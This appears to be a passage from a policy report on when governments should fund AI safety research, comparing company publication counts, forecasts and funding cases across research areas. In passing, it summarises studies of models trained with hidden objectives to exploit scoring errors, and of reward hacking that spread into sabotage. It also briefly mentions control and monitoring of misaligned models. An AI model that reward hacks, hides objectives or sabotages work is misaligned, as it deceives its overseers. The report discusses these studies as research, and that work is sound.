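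Grants and liability also work better together. Suppose the government funds the research and publishes the method, but using it costs a company $50 million. A company liable for accidents gains $100 million from using the method, so it does. Without liability, the company gains nothing and has no financial reason to use the method, even though the research was free.

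## What AI companies research and what they leave out

A funder using the externality test needs to estimate *p*, the chance that a company would do the research anyway. Companies rarely announce their research plans, so most of the evidence comes from counting their publications. Delaney and colleagues did this for three companies in 2024 and forecast which topics would stay neglected. Enough time has passed to check part of that forecast.

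### The 2024 forecast

Delaney and colleagues drew up their eleven areas from existing research agendas and expert advice. They then looked through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and searched an online archive for papers whose first author worked at one of these companies. They assigned each of the 80 papers they found to the area that fitted it best.

Honesty research aims to make a model report what it believes. Power-seeking research examines whether a model tries to acquire money, computing power or influence as a step towards other goals. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a pathogen, from a trained model. Control research looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

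| Area | Papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | 31 | 39% | No large fall |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | No large fall |
| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Some increase |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Stays neglected |
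| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Some increase |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Stays neglected |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stays neglected |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Some increase |

Delaney and colleagues based their forecast on three incentives for companies to do research: improving their reputation, complying with regulation, and making their products more useful. Research on human feedback serves all three because it makes a chatbot less offensive, less likely to produce illegal content, and more helpful. Even within this area, they expected companies to prefer techniques that were nearly ready to use over speculative ones, such as debate between AI systems.

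AI companies have three reasons to avoid research on model organisms. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may alarm the public and give regulators a reason to act. If its products later cause harm, the research could be evidence that it knew about the danger. Model organisms are also simpler than the best AI systems, so a company learns little from them about improving its products.

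Companies have different reasons to neglect the other two areas. When agents from several companies cause an accident together, it may be unclear who is to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent such accidents. Safety by design could take many years and might produce less capable systems, at least at first.

The zeros in the table don't show that companies did no research in those areas. If 3% of all company safety papers were about multi-agent safety, a sample of 80 would still have about a one in eleven chance of containing none. Delaney and colleagues also knew of relevant work that their search had missed, including Google DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents. It didn't qualify for reasons such as its first author and the words in its title.

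### How the forecast has held up

The forecast was too pessimistic about model organisms. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have the secret aim of exploiting errors in the software that scored its answers. Four teams that didn't know the aim then tried to discover it, and three succeeded.

OpenAI published similar work that year. In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained models on harmful material, such as insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, but a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to reverse the effect. Researchers outside the company had discovered the problem a few months earlier.

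In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL". They taught a model some ways to cheat on coding exercises that Anthropic had used to train its real products. The model learned to cheat and also began to attempt sabotage in other settings.

That makes at least three papers in 2025, compared with one in the 31 months that Delaney and colleagues studied. They had said Anthropic might continue this research whatever its incentives, because its researchers had pioneered it, but they didn't say the same of OpenAI. But three papers don't show how large the area has become, and they could still be a small share of what the companies publish.

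The forecast was more accurate on multi-agent safety. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that research on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent" from company publications up to March 2025. Their evidence is only partly independent, because they reused some of Delaney and colleagues' data. In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Distributional AGI Safety", which proposes, but doesn't test, ways to manage the dangers of large groups of cooperating agents.

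The evidence on safety by design is only indirect. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. The number of papers on agent foundations, a branch of safety by design that tries to define ideas such as agency mathematically, hardly changed, from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. Their share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the total number of safety papers rose from about 34 to about 1,300. These figures include papers from universities, so they are weak evidence about what companies research.

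Other funders sometimes support research that AI companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues noted, for example, that Britain's ARIA had committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme.

Control research has grown. Google DeepMind's "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025) describes monitoring and access controls that should limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned.

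### Why the forecast missed

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the companies' values out of their analysis. All three companies began partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but it was unclear how this would affect their choice of topics, and profit might come to matter more. However, interpretability was the second-largest area in their data, mainly because of Anthropic, even though it did little to impress ordinary customers. Delaney and colleagues suggested that Anthropic's values and history might explain this better than commercial incentives.

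Companies' incentives to study a safety problem can also change. Companies have a clearer commercial reason to study cheating now than in 2024, because a coding assistant that cheats on its tests is a bad product as well as a possible danger. Outside research can also lead companies to study a problem, as when OpenAI followed up one that others had found.

Public concern may also have made companies more willing to publish alarming results. If customers and politicians already worry about deceptive AI, investigating it may make a company look more responsible, whereas the forecast assumed that evidence of dangerous behaviour would mostly hurt the company that revealed it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

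Estimates of *p* can therefore become outdated within a year or two. The true value could also fall, because a company that does research out of conviction may stop when its leadership changes or its investors demand more profit.

However, misjudging how much research companies will do in a whole area doesn't necessarily ruin a grant programme. Suppose there are 50 worthwhile experiments on model organisms, each with the same cost and value as project B in the earlier example. If companies will do one of them, the average chance that they will do any particular experiment is 2%, and funding it publicly gains £2.6 million. If they will do ten, the chance is 20% and the gain is £2.1 million. A tenfold increase in company activity therefore reduces the gain from a grant by only about a fifth, though the reduction would be larger if companies chose the best experiments first.

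### Research before and after release

Strauss and colleagues included research on AI systems that people already use, which Delaney and colleagues excluded. They collected 9,439 papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies and six American universities. The papers were on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and 1,178 of them were about safety or reliability. The companies' safety research was mostly about training models to behave well and testing them before release.

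Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on risky uses and effects of AI, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. They found that these made up 4% of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, and 6% of the universities'. The search used keywords, so it could count a paper about using AI for financial analysis even if the paper had nothing to do with safety. Only 18% of the finance papers were related to safety.

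The table converts their main results into papers per thousand, since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

| Topic | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including made-up answers and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Auditing, disclosure and standards | 5 | 4 |
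| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 | 4 |

The companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate, but about misinformation at only a third of the universities' rate. This fits the companies' commercial incentives. Customers will pay for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes, while misinformation often harms people who aren't customers.

Commercial incentives don't easily explain the companies' general emphasis on catastrophic risks. Trout expected these incentives to favour work on everyday failures, yet Strauss and colleagues think company research has moved towards existential risk. They attribute this partly to the beliefs of the people who work on AI safety. Another possible explanation is that companies fix everyday failures without writing papers about them.

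Universities also publish little on several of these topics, even though they have no chatbot business to protect. One reason may be that they lack the data. A company can see how millions of people use its chatbot and where it goes wrong, while outside researchers rely on news reports and a few old collections of conversations. A grant to study whether chatbots are addictive may achieve little if the researchers can't see how people use them.

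Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give approved academics limited samples of their records and give accredited auditors more of them. Participating companies would need legal protection, because people could otherwise use the records to sue them. For this kind of research, a rule on data access might do more good than a larger budget.

More recent counts suggest the gap remains. *Brainrot* (2026) found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with harms to people's thinking and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills. Silva found that 94% of safety papers between 2020 and 2025 relied on automated measurements. Neither count separates companies from universities, so both may be neglecting these topics.

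### Why counting papers can mislead

Companies keep some research secret, and the amount probably varies by topic. A company that publishes a defence against attacks on its models may help attackers get around it, whereas a paper on interpretability carries less risk. Suppose companies publish 90% of their interpretability projects but only 30% of their robustness projects. The 19 interpretability papers would then represent about 21 projects and the 10 robustness papers about 33, so companies would be doing more research on robustness despite publishing fewer papers on it.

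Companies may also be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, and they cite a news report that it was holding back research for competitive reasons. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which have less reason for secrecy, so part of the fall may have another cause, such as gaps in the database.

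Secret research makes *p* higher than the published record suggests. The higher *p* weakens the case for public funding, but the secrecy strengthens it, as it did for project A.

The number of safety papers also depends heavily on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* counted more than 2,000 at leading conferences in 2025 alone, while Silva counted 2,182 over six years, although the two studies used several of the same conferences. Silva used a narrower definition, which put most research on discrimination and privacy under ethics, and robustness work on systems already in use under reliability.

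Companies don't use the word "safety" consistently. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's publications, found that the company's web articles used "AI safety" for a wide range of concerns, while its research papers separated topics such as policy, harmful content and reliability. Searching for "safety" in the web articles could therefore give quite a different impression of the company than searching for it in the papers.

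Much company research never becomes a conventional paper. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), for example, cites a post on Anthropic's alignment blog and the technical document that OpenAI released with GPT-5.5. Delaney and colleagues would have missed a safety result that appeared only in places like these.

Papers also differ greatly in the resources they require. One may take a student three months, while another may take thirty engineers a year and millions of dollars of computing, yet each counts as one paper. Counting citations instead makes companies look much more important. In the data that Strauss and colleagues used, Anthropic's generative AI papers averaged 131 citations each, compared with 19 for Carnegie Mellon's.

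Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how much effort it took or how much safer it made anyone. One missing paper can also distort a company's total. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to omit OpenAI's main paper on training chatbots with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by more than 70%.

Figures on staff and computing power for each topic would be much better evidence of what companies are doing. Governments could ask for these in confidence, although companies would still have to decide what to count as safety research.

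### Proofs for open-source software

Anthropic has done some work that a funder might have expected no company to pay for. In October 2026 it announced that its AI, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are free code that many programs share. Anthropic did this with Theorem, a startup that specialises in such proofs.

Programmers often check these libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that none are left. Anthropic and Theorem took existing fuzz tests and turned each one into a mathematical statement that the program will finish without crashing or misusing memory, whatever the input. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and a separate program called Rocq checked every step.

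According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and all inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They apply to a simplified model of one type of computer and don't rule out other kinds of bug. Keles warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that verified software can still go wrong.

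OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that during this work Claude also found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One error, in the widely used library libexpat, meant that certain inputs could make the program write outside the memory set aside for them.

A fix to a free library is close to a pure public good, but Anthropic is publishing only some of the project's materials. The published materials include the proofs for programs that needed no changes and descriptions of what it tried and failed to prove.

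Anthropic still had its own reasons to do the work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough. A company that sells powerful AI has an interest in making the world less vulnerable to it. The project also advertised Claude's abilities at a time when, as Keles observes, this kind of proof is becoming more commercially valuable.

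Falling costs probably mattered as well. Proofs like these used to take experts years, but Anthropic said this project took a few weeks. Suppose the publicity and new customers were worth $10 million to the company, and the proofs would have cost $100 million to write by hand but cost $5 million with AI. The company would have refused before and would agree now, even though its values and the benefit to society hadn't changed. As AI becomes able to do most of the work on other research topics, *p* could rise for them in the same way if a computer can check the results.

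The project wouldn't have changed the 2024 count, because it makes ordinary software more secure and Delaney and colleagues counted only research on making AI systems themselves safe. For the same reason, it doesn't contradict their forecast for safety by design, even though the project and safety by design both use mathematical proof.

It is also only one case, and an unusually visible one. Companies publicise the public goods they provide but seldom mention the ones they considered and dropped, so a funder can't use cases like this to estimate how often companies will provide such goods. But a funder can ask whether the cost of a project is likely to fall soon. A government that had paid experts to write these proofs in 2024 might have got some of them earlier, but probably at many times the price.

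## The test applied to six research areas

Counting publications gives a funder a rough idea of what companies will research without public money. To judge whether an area deserves a grant, the funder also needs to know who gains from the research, how much of that gain a company can capture, whether a company would share its results, and whether outsiders have the access to do the work. The answers vary a lot across six areas: learning from human feedback, interpretability, evaluations, multi-agent safety, safety by design, and defences outside AI companies.

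The formula for the gain from public funding accounts for all four of these questions except access. It assumes that research works equally well whoever does it. Suppose a university team does project B from the earlier example but can study only older, weaker models, so its results are worth half as much. The gain from the grant then falls from £2.1 million to £0.1 million.

### What outsiders can reach

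Computing power is the most obvious obstacle. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts companies' computing power at more than 1,000 times that of universities. At that ratio, work that keeps a company's computers busy for one day would take a university almost three years. But most safety experiments are far smaller, and a grant can pay for rented computers.

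But a grant can't buy access that a company refuses to sell. How much this matters depends on the question.

| What researchers want to know | What they need |
|---|---|
| Whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice | An ordinary account |
| Which patterns inside a model go with lying | The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves |
| Whether people come to depend on chatbots | Records of real conversations |
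| Whether the next model will be dangerous | The model before its release |

Anyone can download the weights of some models, but companies keep the weights of most of the best ones secret.

Company staff also see new models first. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) writes that OpenAI's researchers use models months before the public does. For every day of human work, the median researcher there gets the equivalent of 3.1 days of work from AI agents. An outside team could therefore spend a year on a problem that company staff have already seen and fixed. Universities are also losing people who might do the research. Frazier describes friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities.

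Sometimes a company sells a model but limits what customers may do with it. According to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, Anthropic built safeguards into its Fable model to stop outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI, while its own researchers used it for that purpose. Such safeguards could also slow outside safety research, because a filter may not be able to distinguish a new method of safety training from a new way to make models more capable.

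Governments are better placed than universities to test frontier models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes an arrangement that could give American security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Companies can decline, and the agencies can't block a release. This helps officials who test models themselves, but not a professor who has a government grant but no access to the models.

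### Learning from human feedback

A company can capture much of the value of learning from human feedback, because the method makes its chatbots better products. It can also save money by improving the method. Delaney and colleagues describe a version in which one AI model evaluates another's answers against written rules, which reduces the need for human raters.

Public money for making ordinary chatbots follow instructions better would add little. Companies now compete on how their chatbots behave, so they probably share less of this work than they did in 2017. Secrecy normally strengthens the case for a grant, but here an outside team would mostly rediscover what several companies already know, with fewer raters and weaker models.

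The case is different for tasks that people can't judge. One method, iterated distillation and amplification, begins with a person helped by many copies of a trusted, moderately capable AI. This team can usually do a task better than the person alone. Researchers train a stronger AI to imitate the team, give the person many copies of the new AI, and repeat.

The method works only if good behaviour survives every round. If each round had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of getting through 20 rounds without one would be about two in three. Knowing whether the real figure is closer to 0.1% or 10% would help every developer, but it wouldn't improve any developer's chatbot this year. Outsiders can do some of this work cheaply. In one kind of experiment, a weak model supervises a stronger one to simulate people supervising an AI more capable than they are, and both models can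 be small.

Companies may soon have their own reasons to pay for research on supervision, though. A company whose agents do several days of work for each day of a researcher's time already has more output than its staff can check. If that gives it a strong reason to study supervision, grants for this research could be useful only for a short time.

There is also a good argument for publicly funding research on flattery and false confidence, which harm users in ways they may not notice. Companies are arguably training their models towards the wrong target. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one six times out of ten, training will make confident wrong answers more common. Customers may like the result, so a company has little reason to correct it. This is a much weaker argument for funding the whole area, including the ordinary work.

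### Interpretability

A reliable way to detect when a model is lying would help every developer, as well as regulators and the public. The company that found it would capture some of the value, because the same tools can help engineers find out why a product goes wrong. Rules that require AI decisions to be explainable could give companies another reason to fund this research. Companies also publish a lot of it.

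Companies already do much of the interpretability work and share it, and a grant adds least when both are true. Suppose an interpretability project costs £1 million and is worth £5 million, a company has a 70% chance of doing it anyway, and the company's published version would give society 90% of the value. With the same 30p cost of taxation as before, the gain from public funding is £1.25 million. If the chance were 20%, the gain would be £3 million. The project is still worth funding at 70%, but many others should come first.

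Universities are fairly well suited to interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models, and that the work produces papers, which academics need for their careers. Outsiders usually can't check whether a technique that works on a small, open model also works on the best closed ones, because that requires either the weights or a company willing to run the experiment.

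Supervised access would therefore probably do more for interpretability than a large grant programme. A government could ask companies to let a few outside teams run experiments on closed models, using the companies' own computers and without copying the weights. This would take some staff time and carry some security risk for the companies, but it would need little public money.

This verdict could be wrong because so few companies do the research. Much of the published work came from Anthropic, perhaps more because of its values than for profit. If such a company had a 20% chance each year of closing its interpretability programme, the programme would have only about a one in three chance of lasting five years. Rebuilding a field takes a long time, so there is a reasonable case for funding a few university groups to preserve the expertise. Ideally, those groups would pursue ideas that companies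 have not tried, which Delaney and colleagues call different "bets".

### Evaluations as public goods

Companies run many safety evaluations, but they can't capture much of the value of a good new test. Once it becomes a public standard, rivals can use it, regulators can rely on it, and customers can compare products with it, without paying the people who designed it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model what follows. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. In their model, a company's score is:

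true quality + bias + (random error / *B*)

*B* is the benchmark's validity, or how well its questions distinguish better models from worse ones. If validity falls to a third of its original level, the random part of the error triples. A test that was accurate to within 2 points would then be accurate only to within 6, and a 5-point lead would be weak evidence that one model is better.

Benchmarks become less valid as models improve. A question separates models only if its difficulty is close to what the best of them can do, since a question that every model gets right doesn't show which is better. Models surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, within 18 months of its release. Leaked questions also reduce validity, because a model may have memorised the answers during training.

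Replacing worn-out test questions gets more expensive, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. Esposito and Zhang support this with pay data on more than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and financial professionals who did AI training and evaluation work through the platform micro1. People earned more for this work than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. These figures show that hard judgement is expensive, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that they don't measure the value of better tests to society.

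Esposito and Zhang explain underinvestment the same way Arrow does. Suppose a test's value to society, in millions of dollars, is 20 times the square root of what its developer spends on it. The best amount for society is $100 million, which produces $200 million of value. A developer that collects a quarter of the value would spend only $6.25 million and produce $50 million. They assume that developers collect only part of the value and don't estimate how much, so the conclusion that developers underinvest is more reliable than the size of the gap in this example.

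Companies also have a reason to favour tests on which their models score well. Without falsifying any scores, they can influence which abilities a test covers, which failures it leaves out, and when its designers retire it. Esposito and Zhang show that this incentive grows with the rewards for a high score. Companies will therefore try harder to influence a benchmark that decides whether they may sell a model than one that only decides who wins an academic prize.

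Unlike other research, test questions soon stop working once a public institute publishes them. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current questions secret but publishing the procedure, including who wrote the questions, how the institute checks for leaks, and how close the test is to becoming unusable. By that standard, the American center at NIST could justify keeping its test questions secret, but not its methods.

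Outsiders can run many of these tests with an ordinary account. They have much less access for the most important ones, which require unreleased models or models with safeguards switched off.

The case for public money here is strong, but tests can become obsolete almost as soon as they are built. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest cyber range the UK AI Security Institute had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. If every expensive test is useful for only a few months, a government could spend more each year without knowing any more about the latest models.

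This objection is weaker for safety tests than for rankings. Esposito and Zhang give no credit to a question that every model fails, because it doesn't separate them. But a test of whether AI can shut down a power grid is very useful while every model fails it, and useful again when one first passes, because the government needs to know that. Funders should therefore pay for teams that can keep building tests, and not expect any single test to last.

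### Auditors by 31 December

Rules can create demand for evaluations, as a law did for project B in the earlier example. The White House accord of September 2026 included independent audits, and President Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord gave no dates. In December, the six companies that had signed it agreed some with the government's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

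| Deadline | What SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

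These promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Even so, with six large companies looking for auditors at once, routine testing should be easier to sell, so a grant for it will add less than it would have a year ago.

The deadline gives auditors much less reason to invent new tests. An auditor that spent $20 million on a better way to detect hidden abilities would have to recover the money from a handful of clients, and some of them might prefer a competitor with an easier test. A company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to avoid one that finds serious faults twice as often as another.

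Public money would therefore do the most good by paying for difficult tests that every auditor had to use. A government could also assign auditors to companies or pay the auditors from a levy. Either would require a change in the rules but very little research money. NIST's encryption competition is an encouraging precedent because rivals accepted a neutral judge. But the competitors wanted others to look for flaws in their ciphers, while companies usually hope an auditor will find none.

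### Multi-agent safety

Companies have less reason to prevent accidents between their agents because blame is hard to assign. Suppose a shopper's agent, a seller's agent and a bank's agent each follow their instructions but together send £1 million to a fraudster. The victim would need records from three companies to show which agent made the mistake, and might well give up.

The research is also difficult for a company to do alone. If ten companies each have one agent, there are 45 possible pairs. A company that can examine only its own agent can't study any of those pairs properly, while a neutral laboratory with an account at each company could test all 45. This is a rare area where outsiders may have better access than the companies, provided no company suspends their accounts because the tests look like misuse.

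A good place to start would be methods for tracing failures, such as common records of what information each agent had and what it did. These would help investigators and also make liability work better. If courts can tell whose agent caused an accident, companies have a reason to pay for prevention, and public funders can do less. A company may not want to develop such methods itself, since they could produce evidence against it. Britain already funds related work through ARIA, which wants the tools from its Safeguarded AI programme to help people audit systems of many agents.

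Businesses will probably solve this problem themselves for agents that share an owner or a marketplace. AI companies run large teams of their own agents and want them to cooperate. Banks and online marketplaces lose money when agents misbehave on their systems, and they can set rules and exclude suppliers that break them. Businesses are less likely to solve the problem for agents that meet on the open internet, where nobody sets the rules, so public money should concentrate there.

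The evidence for neglect is still weak. It comes mainly from the near absence of company papers, and a company that had seen two agents fix prices together might well not publish the finding.

### ARIA's programme and safety by design

Research on proving that an AI system will stay within safe limits is, in theory, close to an ideal case for public funding. If it succeeded, everyone would gain, and the discoverer would collect only a small part of the value. The work could take many years and might fail completely. Outsiders need mathematicians more than access to secret models, so they face a smaller barrier than in other areas.

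Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is a large practical test of that idea. The original plan was for a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system control something important only after a series of checks. For a power grid, it would work roughly as follows:

1. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the grid.
2. They write a specification of acceptable behaviour, such as a limit on how much the AI may raise the risk of a blackout.
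3. The AI proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that it meets the specification if the model is right.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof and rejects the proposal if any step is wrong.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency planned to give £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, to a non-profit that would develop the machine learning for this. Up to five teams received money to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline for the main applications, ARIA cancelled the competition.

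ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the reason. David Dalrymple, the programme director, had come to expect AI companies to soon produce many of the necessary abilities "by default". He also thought ARIA would probably not have chosen any of the teams. In terms of the externality test, *p* had risen so far during the programme that the grant no longer made sense. The Advanced Technology Program struggled for years to predict what companies would do, whereas ARIA changed its mind in a few conversations because a handful of people had the authority to decide.

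This was probably the right decision, but the teams had prepared proposals for a competition that no longer existed, and others may hesitate to apply to ARIA again. "By default" was also only a forecast about what AI would be able to do. It didn't show that companies would offer outsiders the same guarantees or use a gatekeeper themselves.

ARIA moved the £18 million into open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme also changed course because an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. By May its tools were fully funded, with some money left for applications. The programme should end in late 2027.

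Applicants can now propose to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Successful teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. ARIA still lists at least eleven active projects on the underlying mathematics, but has closed others, including one on learning-theoretic AI safety. So the programme now spends less on making AI itself provably safe than its name suggests.

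### Do cheap proofs change the case?

Machine-written proofs have made this kind of work much cheaper. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that proofs suit AI well because the checker rejects a bad proof and the model tries again, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. Kleppmann also expected AI to increase the demand for proofs, since people will want some assurance about code that no person has read.

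Lower costs can strengthen the case for public money before they weaken it. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a free software library, and a proof that it can't crash would be worth £2,000 to each of them, or £2 million in total.

| Cost of the proof | Result |
|---|---|
| £20 million | Nobody should pay, because the proof costs more than it is worth |
| £500,000 | The proof is worth having, but no single business would pay for it |
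| £1,500 | Any of the businesses would pay for it alone |

AI has moved some libraries from the first row to the second, where a grant does the most good. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries show that a company may pay at that stage for its own reasons. As costs keep falling, more libraries will reach the last row and need no grant.

Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle what to prove. A bank could prove that its software never creates or destroys money, but a thief could still use that software to move someone else's savings. Ammann expects people's trust to depend increasingly on specifications, and on the assumptions behind them, as machines take over the proofs. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends benchmarks for writing specifications, along with tools that ordinary programmers can use. It also considers verifying widely used programs of under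 200,000 lines a lower-risk option, if there are concrete plans to get people to use the results.

Public money should therefore go to specifications, shared tools and the underlying theory, while companies and their models write more of the proofs. ARIA could be wrong again, because progress in AI overtook its machine learning plans within about two years and could overtake its tools just as quickly. ARIA replies that better models will make the tools more valuable, and that companies can use the tools for training. But this means a safety programme will also help make AI more capable.

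A different weakness of the theory is that nobody knows how to specify "causes no serious harm" for an AI that talks to millions of people, and doing so may be impossible. A funder has to accept that most of the money spent on that question could produce nothing useful.

### Defences outside AI companies

Research can also make the world harder to damage, whatever AI companies do. Better protection for infrastructure would benefit everyone who depends on hospitals, water supplies and power grids, most of whom will never buy a security product. An attack that disables a water company's computers for a week costs the company some income, but it also leaves the town without water.

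Businesses do sell some of these defences. On 28 July 2026, Microsoft launched its first AI model for cybersecurity and a system of AI agents for network defenders (Poireault, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives*). *Nvidia backs open AI security alliance with tech giants* (Tarre, 2026) reported the same day that Nvidia and other companies had formed an alliance to give defenders shared tools.

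These launches are the best evidence against funding research on infrastructure. If companies will sell defences to those who can pay and give some tools away, publicly funded research may only duplicate those products. Helping a small hospital buy an existing product might be better than paying for research on a new one.

Still, commercial defences tend to go to customers with money, and an alliance of suppliers will probably choose tools that suit its members. Old equipment is a harder problem. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send signals along dedicated wires and now send them over the internet. ARIA's Dalrymple suggested protecting these connections with a firewall that researchers could prove secure. Thousands of operators could use one design, but few could afford to develop it.

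Defenders may also need access to strong models more than they need money. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a more powerful model than Fable, seemingly for fear that the wrong people would use it to hack. Cybersecurity organisations can now apply to use the model, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may struggle to qualify. Grants for defending such programs should come with approved access to a strong model.

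Outside defences also include ways to verify international agreements. If two countries agreed to limit the training of powerful AI, each would want to check that the other was complying. An inspector might need to confirm, without learning company or government secrets, that a data centre was not running a forbidden training job. No AI company could sell such a method to ordinary customers, and companies that dislike limits have a reason not to develop it.

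Nuclear test verification provides a precedent. In the 1960s the American government paid for research on distinguishing underground nuclear tests from earthquakes, and for a worldwide network of about 120 seismograph stations. The network's data also helped confirm the theory of plate tectonics. Few private investors would have paid for the research or the network, because governments were the only customers for treaty verification.

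Universities can study much of the mathematics and hardware without access to the best models, but they would eventually need to test their methods in real data centres, which only companies and governments can arrange. Publication is mostly desirable, because a country is unlikely to trust a method that its rival developed in secret.

This research would be wasted if governments never reached an agreement, but they may refuse to sign one because they can't check whether others are complying. If an agreement would be worth £2 billion to a country, a £20 million research programme would pay for itself by raising the chance of an agreement by one percentage point. Whether research could do that depends more on politics than on economics.

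### The verdicts

Some areas are split in two because the answers differ within them. High confidence means a year of new evidence would be unlikely to reverse the verdict, and low confidence means it easily could.

| Research | What is most lacking | Verdict on public research money | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for ordinary products | Independence, for work on flattery and false confidence | Very little | High |
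| Supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge | Money | Yes, but review it often | Medium |
| Interpretability | Access to the weights of the best models | A modest amount, for ideas that companies neglect | Medium |
| Inventing difficult safety tests | Money and independence | Yes, a high priority | High |
| Routine audits | Independence, and publication of methods | Little, because companies can pay | Medium |
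| Safety between different companies' agents | Money, and permission to test | Yes, starting with ways to trace failures | Medium |
| Theory of safe design | Money | Yes, as a long shot | Low |
| Proofs for shared software | Money for specifications and tools | Yes, until costs fall further | Medium |
| Protecting infrastructure | Access to strong models, and money for shared designs | Only where no supplier serves the users | Medium |
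| Verifying international agreements | Money, then access to data centres | Yes | High that companies won't pay, low on how much it would achieve |

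## When public funding displaces private effort or adds risk

The formula for the gain from public funding leaves out any harm from displaced private money. If a grant saves an AI company money, the company might spend it on making its models more capable, and some of the extra danger would fall on other people.

### Where the saved money goes

Suppose companies spend everything they save on capability research. Funding project A, which a company had a 90% chance of doing anyway, brought a gain of £600,000. That gain disappears if each extra £1 of capability research does more than 67p of net harm to others. For project B, which had a 20% chance of being done anyway, the harm would have to exceed £10.50 per £1. So if displaced money does harm, it matters even more to choose research that companies won't do.

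The harm per pound is very uncertain. If companies spend £100 billion a year on AI and that spending adds one percentage point to the chance of a £10 trillion disaster, the expected harm is £1 for every £1 spent, and funding A would be a mistake. If it adds a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm is 10p per £1, and A is still worth funding. Any benefits to others would reduce these figures.

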